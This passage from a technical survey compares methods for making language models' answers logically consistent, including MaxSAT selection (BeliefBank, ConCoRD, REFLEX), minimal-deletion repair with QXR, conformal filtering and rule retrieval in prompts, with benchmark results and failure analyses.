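| Larger Macaw, consistency | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

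The estimated relations gave a higher F1 than the supplied rules with both models, which is surprising because the rules had generated many of the correct labels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering them by confidence may work better than strictly following a fixed list. It may also help that the NLI model can link pairs of statements that the list doesn't cover. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the BeliefBank paper, where the smaller Macaw started from an F1 of only 0.69 on nearly the same questions.

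Two further tests used questions with open answers. ConVQA contains groups of related questions about an image, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?", and ConCoRD chose between the top two answers to each. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions. ConCoRD compared the top four answers to each with a sentence from a relevant document and treated that sentence as true, so this test measures agreement with a given text rather than between answers. For the question about Australia's first capital, the base model's top answer was Canberra, but the added sentence named Melbourne and ConCoRD switched to it.

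The last column of the next table gives the score of an oracle, a hypothetical system that always picks the best candidate. The ConVQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the Natural Questions scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Test and base model | Top answer | ConCoRD | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConVQA, LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| ConVQA, ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
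| Natural Questions, T5 small | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Natural Questions, T5 large | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| Natural Questions, T5 3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

ConCoRD improved on the top answer every time, but it closed only 18% to 30% of the gap to the oracle. For one base model in each of the three tests, Mitchell and colleagues counted the changes that improved the result and those that made it worse: 723 against 277 on BeliefBank, 576 against 238 on ConVQA and 168 against 69 on Natural Questions. In each test, nearly three in ten changes made the result worse. The changes help on average, but a user who sees a changed answer cannot tell whether it is better or worse than the original.

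### Generating explanations before selecting

BeliefBank and ConCoRD compare answers to questions already asked, so they have nothing to compare if a user asks only one question. Two other systems have the model generate related statements first, then use a MaxSAT solver to choose among the original candidate answers.

#### Maieutic prompting

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to decide whether a single statement is true. The method is named after Socrates' way of drawing out what a person already believes. GPT-3 must explain why the statement might be true and why it might be false. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one explanation for "false" is that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek.

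The method then tests each explanation by asking the model to judge both the explanation and its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation is "logically integral" and that branch stops. If the model gives the same verdict on both, the method asks it to explain that explanation. Jung and colleagues allowed at most two levels and 18 explanations, and discarded branches that never reached an integral statement.

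The weight of an explanation E at the end of a branch is

w = [P(true | E) − P(true | not E)] ÷ [P(true | E) + P(true | not E)],

where P(true | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If both are 0.9, the weight is zero, because a model that accepts a statement and its negation equally has given no evidence for either.

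The links between statements come either from the model's own probabilities or from an NLI model. In the Captain Kirk example, the link is that if Kirk is a Star Trek character, he is not part of Star Wars. The solver then assigns truth values to the statements, including the original one, to maximize the total weight satisfied.

On Com2Sense, a test of common sense, the method reached 72.5% accuracy, against 58.1% for asking GPT-3 directly and 61.4% for self-consistency voting over 20 samples. On two other tests, it beat voting by about 9 and 15 points. With only one level of explanations, it scored 61.3% on Com2Sense, no better than voting, so the gain depended on having the model explain its own doubtful explanations. Accuracy also fell to 65.6% when the links came from GPT-3's own probabilities instead of the NLI model.

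#### REFLEX

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFLEX, which builds a larger network of statements and also checks the rules it generates. One example is the question of which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. When asked about each animal separately, the model answers yes to both and is more confident about the spider.

REFLEX turns each option into a statement and has the model generate premises that would support it. For the giraffe, the premises are that a giraffe is a mammal and that mammals give live birth. For the spider, they are that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion. It repeats the process for the premises, up to five levels deep, and adds the negation of every statement. The result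 is a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules connecting them, with more than 350 statements per question on average.

The solver works with three kinds of rules:

- Implications that the model generated, such as the one from "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth" to "giraffes give live birth".
- Soft rules that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.
- For the answer options, a hard rule that at least one is true and a soft rule that no more than one is.

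After the solver chooses the truth values, REFLEX discards any rules that still conflict with them. In the example, the solver labels "spiders give live birth" false, and the system correctly answers "giraffe". The remaining statements and rules show how the system reached that answer.

The base model was Entailer, with 11 billion parameters. On the test sets, consistency rose from 87.0% to 96.1% for EntailmentBank, from 88.2% to 95.9% for OBQA and from 85.7% to 96.6% for QuaRTz. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In a test that left out one kind of rule at a time, omitting the rules about negation made the largest difference, lowering consistency on EntailmentBank's development questions from 96.1% to 90.4%.

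These figures measure agreement with implications that the model itself generated, and the solver tries to reduce violations of those same implications. A rise is therefore expected and doesn't establish that the implications are true. Maieutic prompting and REFLEX both build a separate network for each question, so neither prevents contradictions between answers to different questions. Kassner and colleagues list a network that persists across questions as future work.

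### How selection fails

#### No correct candidate

A solver can't select an answer that the model never produced. The candidates for a yes-or-no question always include the correct answer, but those for an open question may not. With LXMERT on ConVQA, the top two answers included the correct one for 82.4% of questions. No selection method could get the other 17.6% right, and for another 11.8% the correct answer was available but ConCoRD didn't select it. More candidates would raise the 82.4% limit, but they would also give the NLI model more pairs to compare, with more chances of a false conflict.

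If the model's candidates for one question are all wrong, the solver may also change a correct answer to another question to fit them. Mitchell and colleagues show a related case, in which the model assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer about an image that ConCoRD changed a correct answer to match it.

#### Weak rules that add up

In BeliefBank, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Macaw had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and each answer weakly suggested a cat. Together they outweighed both the model's correct answer and a strong rule that a rat is not a feline.

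Adding penalties causes the error. Five broken rules with a weight of 0.2 each add up to a larger penalty than one flipped answer with a confidence of 0.9. Adding them would make sense if each rule were independent evidence, but having a tail and catching mice tend to go together, and neither is unique to cats. ConCoRD keeps only the highest-weighted of any duplicate constraints, which helps when two constraints are identical but not when they merely overlap. Making "a rat is not a feline" a hard constraint would have prevented this error, but a false hard constraint would force errors in the same way, and no amount of evidence could outweigh it.

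#### Poorly calibrated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Selection depends heavily on calibration, because the solver has no other information about which of two conflicting answers to keep. If the model is most confident where it is wrong, enforcing the rules replaces correct answers with ones that fit its errors.

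In REFLEX, nearly all the raw confidences were close to 0 or 1, so Kassner and colleagues had to spread them out before using them as weights. They replaced a confidence c with e^(9(c − 1)) for statements and e^(36(c − 1)) for generated implications.

| Raw confidence | Weight of a statement | Weight of an implication, before a final scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
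| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

An implication with a confidence of 0.9 has almost no weight. These formulas adjust the overall scale, but they can't fix a high confidence in a false statement. In one question, the model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide freshwater. The solver therefore changed the model's correct answer that deltas don't always provide freshwater.

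Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the system had missed a rule it needed, and in about another 30% it had failed to correct a false statement. About 10% involved a bad rule that the system kept. One such rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

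#### Tuning for each domain

All of these weights need to be tuned on questions with known answers. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, the best β was about 0.75 to 0.80 on BeliefBank, 0.21 to 0.40 on ConVQA and 0.07 to 0.11 on Natural Questions. A setting that correctly gives the base model most of the weight on one kind of question would give the NLI model too little on another kind, where the NLI model should have most of the influence. The best NLI model also varied, and the strongest one on Natural Questions was the weakest on the other two tests.

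BeliefBank used 1,072 labelled facts to set its weights, even though all its implications and exclusions shared one weight and all its backward rules shared another. REFLEX has nine parameters. It raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the questions used for tuning, but by only 0.5 on test questions from the same source. An organisation using selection on its own documents would need at least a few hundred labelled examples, and probably new ones whenever it changed the model.

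### Selection with newer models

These systems seem to have few direct successors. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 review, still presented BeliefBank and ConCoRD as ways to stop models from contradicting themselves across questions. Recent work has instead applied the same ideas to related problems, sometimes with current models.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) uses a solver to choose among 20 attempts at the same question. In each attempt, the model translates a logic puzzle from a law school admission test into formulas. An attempt gets full weight in the vote if its formulas lead to exactly one answer, half weight if they pass only one of two checks, and none if they lead to no answer. Weighting the votes this way raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.7%. Selection had less room to improve models whose attempts were already mostly correct. GPT-5.2 rose from 93.9% to 94.3%,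 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 95.7%.

*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) compares a solver with a simpler method for choosing which of two sentences best fills a gap in an argument. The solver-based system translates the sentences into formulas, links the formulas with an NLI model and scores both options with MaxSAT.

The first version used only the most confident link for each part of the conclusion. A second version averaged the scores over many sets of links, including sets that left some links out. On one test of missing premises, the second version reduced ties from 65% to 7% of cases and raised accuracy from 20% to 51%. Most of that gain came from breaking ties, since accuracy rose only from 52% to 54% when each tie counted as half correct.

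The same NLI model did better when it was applied directly to the full sentences, without the formulas and the solver. It scored 70% on that test and was also ahead on the other four. Translating sentences into formulas evidently lost information that the NLI model could use. The solver does produce a record of how it reached each choice, but the method that used it was considerably less accurate in these tests.

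*FactReasoner* (2025) is closer to ConCoRD. It splits a long answer into separate claims, retrieves relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia and builds a network of entailments and contradictions between passages and claims. It uses the network to estimate which claims are true, not to choose among candidate answers. *FactCorrector* (2026) then passes the claims it labels false, with the relevant passages, to a language model that rewrites the answer. The rewriting corrected 67% of the false claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones, so rewriting an answer instead of selecting one still risks losing correct claims.

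The best evidence on a recent model comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.1 with web search to estimate the probabilities of future events. The model handled each question separately, so its forecasts could conflict. For example, it might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, although the second outcome implies the first.

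Projection, the numerical counterpart of MaxSAT, replaces the forecasts with the closest set that obeys the rules. If the closest set is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, the two forecasts above both become 45%. Yuan and colleagues compared projection with several other methods on nearly 1,600 questions whose outcomes later became known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

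| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules like the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained language model reconciles the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy less than asking each question ten times and averaging the answers. The trained model was the most accurate. Its input included the probabilities and the reasoning behind each forecast, including the evidence that GPT-5.1 had found. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as projection's. The probabilities alone evidently gave little indication of which forecast was wrong. BeliefBank and ConCoRD have a similar limitation, since they can use only the model's confidence to choose between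 two conflicting answers.

The trained model produces new forecasts instead of choosing among existing ones. It did not remove every violation, and it still requires the rules to be known in advance. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write groups of related questions whose logical relations were already clear. A system that receives separate questions from users would first have to find the relations between them.

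## Deleting the fewest claims that restore consistency

A solver needs a list of the relations between answers to choose between them. Thirty passages returned by a search come with no such list, and translating them into formulas may be impractical. He et al. therefore use a language model only as a judge, which reads a group of claims and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent". Their system, QXR, deletes claims until the judge accepts what remains. The aim is to delete as few claims as possible and so keep the largest coherent subset.

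### Conflict sets and hitting sets

Suppose several passages about a computer outage contain these claims:

- A: The outage began at 9:00.
- B: The outage lasted two hours.
- C: Service returned by 10:00.
- D: The outage began at 8:00.

A, B and C can't all be true, although any two of them can be true together. A and D contradict each other. B, C and D are consistent with one another, so these are the only two minimal conflict sets.

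A hitting set contains at least one claim from every minimal conflict set. {A} is one, and so is {B, D}. Deleting a group of claims restores consistency exactly when the group is a hitting set. If the group contains no claim from some conflict set, that whole set remains and the claims are still inconsistent. Conversely, if the remaining claims are inconsistent, they contain a minimal conflict set from which nothing was deleted, so the group was not a hitting set. The smallest deletion is therefore the smallest hitting set, here {A}. The smallest deletion can remove a true claim. If the outage ran from 9:00 to 9:45, for example, A is true, and B and D are false.

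Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case. A set of claims can also have exponentially many minimal conflict sets, so even listing them may take too long. Exact repair gets easier when conflicts overlap little. For example, if the claims divide into groups with no conflicts between them, a program can repair each group separately.

QXR uses a greedy approximation, which repeatedly deletes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflict sets. With m conflict sets, it deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary, so the limit for ten sets is about 3.3 times as many.

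### QXR on a set of eight claims

QXR repeats three steps until the judge finds no more conflicts:

1. The judge reads the whole set. If it answers "consistent", QXR stops.
2. A search algorithm called QuickXplain narrows the set down to one minimal conflict set.
3. The greedy method chooses a hitting set for the conflict sets found in this round, and QXR deletes it.

Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004 for problems with formal constraints. It splits the set of claims in half and searches one half at a time. Because a conflict may need claims from both halves, it keeps the other half in the judge's input as background during the search.

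Suppose a report on the outage makes eight claims. Claims 3, 4 and 7 are A, B and C from above, and the other five aren't part of any contradiction. The table traces He and colleagues' version of the algorithm, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Query | Claims shown to the judge | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 5–8 | Consistent | The conflict needs something from 1–4 |
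| 3 | 3–8 | Inconsistent | 1 and 2 are not needed |
| 4 | 4–8 | Consistent | 3 is needed |
| 5 | 3, 5–8 | Consistent | 4 is needed |
| 6 | 3, 4 | Consistent | The conflict needs something from 5–8 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | 5 and 6 are not needed |
| 8 | 3, 4, 8 | Consistent | 7 is needed |
| 9 | 3, 4, 7 | Inconsistent | 8 is not needed |

The result is {3, 4, 7}. QXR deletes one of the three, and a tenth query confirms that the other seven claims are consistent. Checking claims 1–4 and 5–8 separately would have found no contradiction, and neither would checking all 28 pairs.

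*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives a formal proof that the result is always minimal, which the algorithm had lacked for sixteen years despite its wide use. Each claim in the result has passed a test like query 4, in which leaving it out removed the contradiction. The proof assumes that the judge is always right and that inconsistency is monotone, meaning that adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. Logic guarantees monotonicity, but a language model's verdicts may not be monotone.

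The greedy step does less in the experiments than its description suggests, because He and colleagues check the whole set of claims at once and so find only one conflict set per round. Every claim in that conflict set is then an equally good choice, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. If claim A contradicts each of B, C and D, the rule may delete B, C and D over three rounds when deleting A would have been enough. The bound of 1 + ln m applies to the conflict sets within one round, so it doesn't limit the total number of deletions across rounds.

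### The number of calls

He and colleagues prove that QXR needs at most

O(I · m · k log N)

queries to the judge. I is the number of rounds, m the number of scopes (groups of claims that have to be consistent), k the size of the largest conflict set found and N the number of claims. With the whole set as a single scope, m is 1. For 30 claims with four conflicting pairs, the expression comes to 4 × 1 × 2 × 4.9, or about 39, compared with 435 queries to check every pair. At 100 claims, checking every pair takes 4,950.

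Big-O notation omits constant factors, so 39 is only a rough guide, and the paper gives no measured call counts. Locating the conflict in the eight-claim example took nine different queries, but the published pseudocode repeats some of them and would make 19 calls unless the program stored earlier verdicts. Removing one claim at a time would have taken eight calls. Splitting the set therefore saves calls only when the set is large and the conflict is small.

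No algorithm could use dramatically fewer queries. Each yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the number of pairs still in question, so finding one hidden pair among 30 claims takes at least nine queries in the worst case. QXR's queries are longer than pairwise ones, since the first in each round contains the whole set. They must also run one after another because each depends on the previous verdict, while all 435 pairwise checks can run at the same time.

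### Results on three test sets

VitaminC and FEVER are collections of factual claims with evidence for or against them. He et al. combined the claims into sets of about 30. Each VitaminC set has two to six planted contradictions, based on small edits to Wikipedia articles. In FEVER, a false claim conflicts with the evidence against it, and one claim can belong to several conflicts. The comparison method, direct judging, shows the model the whole set once and has it return a consistent subset.

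Each cell in the next table gives precision, then recall. Precision is the share of the claims the system kept that belong in a correctly repaired set. Recall is the share of the claims in that set that the system kept. When several repairs are equally small, the scoring uses the one closest to the system's output.

| Model | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
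| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.979 / 0.854 | 0.956 / 0.975 | 0.992 / 0.805 | 0.983 / 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.956 / 0.877 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.995 / 0.833 | 0.981 / 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 / 0.617 | 0.975 / 0.957 | 0.990 / 0.901 | 0.978 / 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 / 0.574 | 0.985 / 0.968 | 0.995 / 0.984 | 0.971 / 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 / 0.730 | 0.973 / 0.990 | 0.989 / 0.821 | 0.988 / 0.980 |
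| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.956 / 0.995 | 0.976 / 0.975 | 0.992 / 0.980 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.955 / 0.603 | 0.968 / 0.978 | 0.970 / 0.780 | 0.964 / 0.990 |

Direct judging usually deletes far more claims than it needs to. The clearest case is Sonnet 4.5 on VitaminC, where nearly all the claims it kept belonged in the set, but it deleted more than a third of the claims it should have kept. Leaving a VitaminC set untouched would give a precision of about 0.86 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven models scored below that F1 with direct judging, and all seven scored above it with QXR.

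Opus 4.6 has the largest recall gap on VitaminC, 0.574 against 0.968, but deleting too many claims can't fully explain it. Its precision was only 0.654, well below what it would have got by deleting nothing. The prompt required the model to retype every claim it kept, so some of its lists were probably empty, cut off or worded differently. Mistral Large 2 had a precision of 0.238 with another version of the prompt. No list of real claims could score that low, because each planted conflict is a pair and one claim of the pair always counts as correct.

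The main direct prompt also asks for consistent facts but not for as many as possible, although the paper describes the task as returning the largest consistent subset. A step-by-step version comes closer by telling the model to find each contradiction and decide which fact to keep. Recall with this version still ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across five models on part of VitaminC. Over-pruning therefore seems to be real, but a better prompt and an output format based on claim numbers might close some of the gap.

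#### Contradictions that remain

QXR had lower precision than direct judging in 11 of the 14 comparisons. Even small differences matter on VitaminC, because each wrongly kept claim is an unresolved contradiction. An average VitaminC set has about 24 claims to keep and four conflicts. With Sonnet 4.5, direct judging loses roughly nine valid claims per set and leaves almost no conflicts, while QXR loses about one and leaves 0.6 conflicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, QXR keeps fewer than two extra valid claims per set and leaves about 1.1 conflicts instead of 0.4. With that model, direct judging would be better for someone who mainly wants a consistent report, even though QXR has the higher F1.

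On FEVER, direct judging with Opus 4.6 beat QXR on both measures, with an F1 of 0.989 against 0.964. The conflicts in FEVER are more obvious, and a model that can repair the set in one call gains nothing from making dozens.

The third test used RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting search results. Each case had 30 snippets and ten annotated conflicts. QXR had a higher F1 than the direct method with four of five models. For example, F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.863 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.861 to 0.904 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, scoring 0.882 with the direct method and 0.870 with QXR. QXR raised Sonnet's recall from 0.814 to 0.854 but lowered its precision from 0.962 to 0.887.

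#### Pairs and joint conflicts

All the conflicts planted in VitaminC are pairs, so it can't show whether QXR finds the conflicts that pairwise checks miss. Conflicts in FEVER may involve more than two claims when the evidence has several parts, but He and colleagues don't report how many do. They also didn't run a pairwise checker, arguing that it needs too many calls and can't certify that a whole set is consistent, though it might have done well on VitaminC. The results show that locating conflicts before deleting claims preserves more of the claims than a single request does, but whether QXR handles conflicts like the one among claims 3, 4 and 7 is untested.

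The scoring doesn't reward keeping true claims over false ones either. On VitaminC, a system that always deleted the true half of each pair would get a perfect score. He et al. suggest giving each claim a deletion cost, so that QXR would tend to delete claims from less reliable sources, but they haven't tested this.

### When the judge is wrong

The set that QXR returns is consistent if the judge is always right. If the judge can make mistakes, the set is guaranteed only to contain none of the conflict sets that QXR found. Any conflict the judge misses in the final check remains, which explains the contradictions left on VitaminC.

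A wrong verdict during the search can also add a harmless claim to the reported conflict. Suppose the judge wrongly answers "consistent" to query 3 in the trace. QuickXplain then treats claim 1 or 2 as part of the conflict and returns {2, 3, 4, 7}. If the tie-breaking rule picks claim 2, QXR deletes a harmless claim and must search for the same conflict again.

Contradictions in real documents are harder to judge than planted ones. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The best automatic detector in that study had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it would rate an inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a consistent one about three times in four. Newer models may do better, but QXR depends on a long series of such judgments.

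### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

Conformal filtering also deletes claims, but it targets those that a model seems unsure about and doesn't look for contradictions. It needs labelled examples, and in return it offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a perfect judge. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, build on a method that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. With 99 example answers and a target of 90%, that method works as follows:

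1. A model splits each example answer into claims and scores each claim, for instance by how many of five alternative answers also contain it. People label the claims true or false.
2. For each example, a program finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
3. The program sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th lowest.
4. For a new answer, it deletes every claim that doesn't score above this threshold.

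The new answer has a threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the answer comes from the same source as the examples, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of them, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, and every claim that survives is true. In general, for a permitted error rate α,

P(every claim kept is true) ≥ 1 − α.

True claims can't contradict each other, so the kept claims are also consistent at least that often.

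The guarantee holds on average over all answers, so a system with a 90% guarantee could be right on nearly all easy questions and only half of the hard ones. What counts as "true" also depends on the labels in the examples. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), an NLI model can label claims by deciding whether a reference text supports them, and the guarantee then covers agreement with that model's labels.

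#### Keeping the steps of an argument together

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, GPT-4 solves a problem about points on a line by writing the slope in two ways and setting the two expressions equal. The older method deletes the second expression but keeps the step that sets "these" equal, which a reader can then no longer follow or check.

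Rubin-Toles and colleagues require coherent factuality, meaning each claim must follow from the earlier claims, the question and accepted facts. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on others. When the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it, and the calibration uses the sets of claims that remain. The remaining answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

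On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, but only 64% of the error-free answers at that setting still contained a correct final answer. A model can also start a new attempt from the remaining steps. GPT's error rate fell from 28% to about 11% when it filled in the gaps between these steps, and to about 17% when it started from the older method's output.

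*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available. The objection applies only partly, because the lower bound of 1 − α holds even if the graphs are poor. Poor graphs are still a practical problem, because they are more likely to make the filter delete too much. GPT-4o struggled with long solutions, and its graphs were nonsensical for biographies, where the facts mostly don't depend on each other.

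#### Empty answers and unfamiliar questions

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on biographies, mathematics and factual questions, with reference texts supplied to the models. At high factuality targets, the filter often left too little of the answer to be useful. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration examples or when the researchers added distracting material. An organisation would therefore need labelled examples that closely match its own questions, and new examples when those questions change.

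A language model can rewrite a filtered answer to make it readable again, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the rewrite may add new false claims. It proposes sampling whole answers from the model on the condition that they fall in a high-confidence region, instead of deleting claims from a finished answer.

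## Putting rules and earlier answers into the prompt

Selection and deletion work on answers the model has already given. Constraint retrieval acts before the model answers a new question, by adding relevant rules or past answers from a store to the prompt.

A reminder may lead the model to a correct answer that was not among the candidates a solver could choose from. But the model may also overlook or misapply the reminder, so the method can't guarantee consistency even if every rule in the store is true and the prompt contains the right ones.

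### BeliefBank's two selection policies

Besides its solver, BeliefBank has a prompt-based repair that Kassner and colleagues call feedback. The program takes three stored answers about the entity in the question and writes them in front of it. Three worked better than other numbers in their trials. They compared two policies for choosing the three:

- The on-topic policy picks stored answers about the entity at random.
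- The relevant policy picks the stored answers that would clash most with a possible answer. The program supposes that the model answers "yes" and uses the rules to find which stored answers this would contradict, then does the same for "no". If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would clash strongly with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both go into the prompt. If nothing would clash, the program falls back on a random answer about the entity.

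Under both policies, the program uses the rules to help choose relevant earlier answers, but it puts only those answers in the prompt. The model must therefore rely on its training for rules such as "mammals are animals".

### The solver against the prompt

Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw the same questions, in ten batches, with each of the two policies, with the solver, and with a combination. The table gives the results after the last batch. This is still the clearest direct comparison of a solver with a prompt, although Macaw is a small model from 2021.

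| What the system does | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Records Macaw's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Adds random answers about other entities | about 72 | about 74 |
| Adds random answers about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Adds the most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Runs the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Adds the most relevant answers and runs the solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Relevant context achieved about three fifths of the solver's gain in F1 but only about a third of its gain in consistency. One reason is that context in a prompt affects only the answer to that question, so a wrong answer from the first batch stays in the store, whereas the solver rechecks all the answers after every batch. The solver also had an advantage in this test because many of the correct labels came from the rules the solver enforces.

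Adding randomly chosen earlier answers about the same entity to the prompt raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Kassner and colleagues speculate that reminders the model produced itself may help by directing its attention to an important fact or by settling an ambiguity, as when "a swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird. This can improve single answers without making them agree with one another. Adding answers about other entities, as a control, gave nearly the same results as adding no context, so most of the gain must come from the content of the reminders rather than the longer prompt.

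Kassner and colleagues also tested a version that first collected Macaw's raw answers to every question, then asked every question again with the most relevant of the other answers in the prompt. F1 was 74.5, compared with 79.5 for the batch-by-batch version, even though there were far more answers to choose reminders from. In the batch-by-batch version, reminders improve some answers, and those improved answers then serve as reminders for later questions. In this version, every reminder was a raw answer, and nearly half of Macaw's raw "yes" answers were wrong.

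### Wrong answers that spread

The same loop can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a poodle is a dog when asked without context. But when the program put Macaw's earlier wrong answer, that a poodle is not a mammal, into the prompt, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog, which is consistent with the earlier answer but also false.

The result therefore depends on the order of the questions. If the question about dogs had come first, the store would have held a correct answer, and that reminder might have prevented the mistake about mammals. When the solver is used alone, the order doesn't matter, because Macaw answers each question without context and the solver ends up with the same collection of answers either way.

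Wrong answers in the prompt can also mislead newer models. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave three such models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked how much of a couple's property the law lets creditors take. Every prompt contained the legal rules and the facts, and some also contained intermediate answers, which gave the most that each exemption could protect of each asset. The original benchmark supplies these answers as steps already solved, but many are wrong. For example, it gives a maximum of $4,450 for a car worth $8,200 because its program counted an exemption only once when the couple could claim it twice. The table shows how many of the 69 final answers were correct.

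| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

All three models solved every case when the prompt gave them only the rules and the facts. With the faulty amounts added, Haiku got 19 cases wrong. Treating the amounts as limits would change the result in 19 cases, and Haiku got 16 of those wrong. Luna and Gemma mostly worked around the errors. Xiao and Cai collected one response per case and condition, so differences of one or two cases may be chance, but Haiku's drop is too large to be chance.

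Even correct intermediate answers didn't help here, and they may have hurt Gemma slightly. Several assets can draw on the same allowance, so each maximum is correct on its own, but the couple can't use them all together. A model that can already work out an answer from the rules gains little from a reminder and may rely on it too much. A running list of earlier answers in the prompt has also lowered accuracy for two newer models.

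### Rules that are present and ignored

Nobody seems to have repeated BeliefBank's comparison on a current model. Most recent tests put written rules into the prompt instead of earlier answers. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) distinguishes triggering a rule, which means recognising that it fits the question, from applying it correctly. A model can fail at either step even when the rule is in the prompt.

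*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 816 problems about airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and income tax. Each prompt contained all the rules for its area, up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper measured whether models picked the right rules and, for baggage and tax only, whether they applied them correctly. On the baggage problems, GPT-4o used only 55% to 62% of the rules it needed, though it correctly applied more than 80% of the rules it used. It got 2% of the easiest problems right and none of the harder ones, since one missed rule usually makes the total wrong.

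Models most often missed rules that apply only in some cases, such as the fees for heavy or large bags. In one problem, a bag was both too heavy, which costs $200, and too large, which costs $30. Under the rules in the prompt, only the higher fee applies, but the model added the two and charged $230.

Models also confused similar rules. A basketball team below the league's salary cap may sign a player under one exception, while a team above the cap has to use another. One model applied the wrong exception and allowed a first-year salary of $12.8 million when the limit was $8.0 million.

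These results no longer describe what models can do. Xiao and Cai gave RuleArena's tax problems to three recent models, none of them its developer's strongest. They also found a mistake in the benchmark. On the tax form, the taxpayer must enter zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the reference answers omitted this rule, so a model that followed it could be marked wrong. In one case the correct result was $703 owed, but the reference answer was a refund of $387. Correcting the mistake changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

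| Model | Correct by the original references | Correct by the revised references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 16% | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | 40% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 87% |

Rescoring the two older models could raise their scores by nine points at most, so it would not erase the improvement since 2024. But GPT-6 Luna still gets about one in eight tax problems wrong with all the rules in its prompt.

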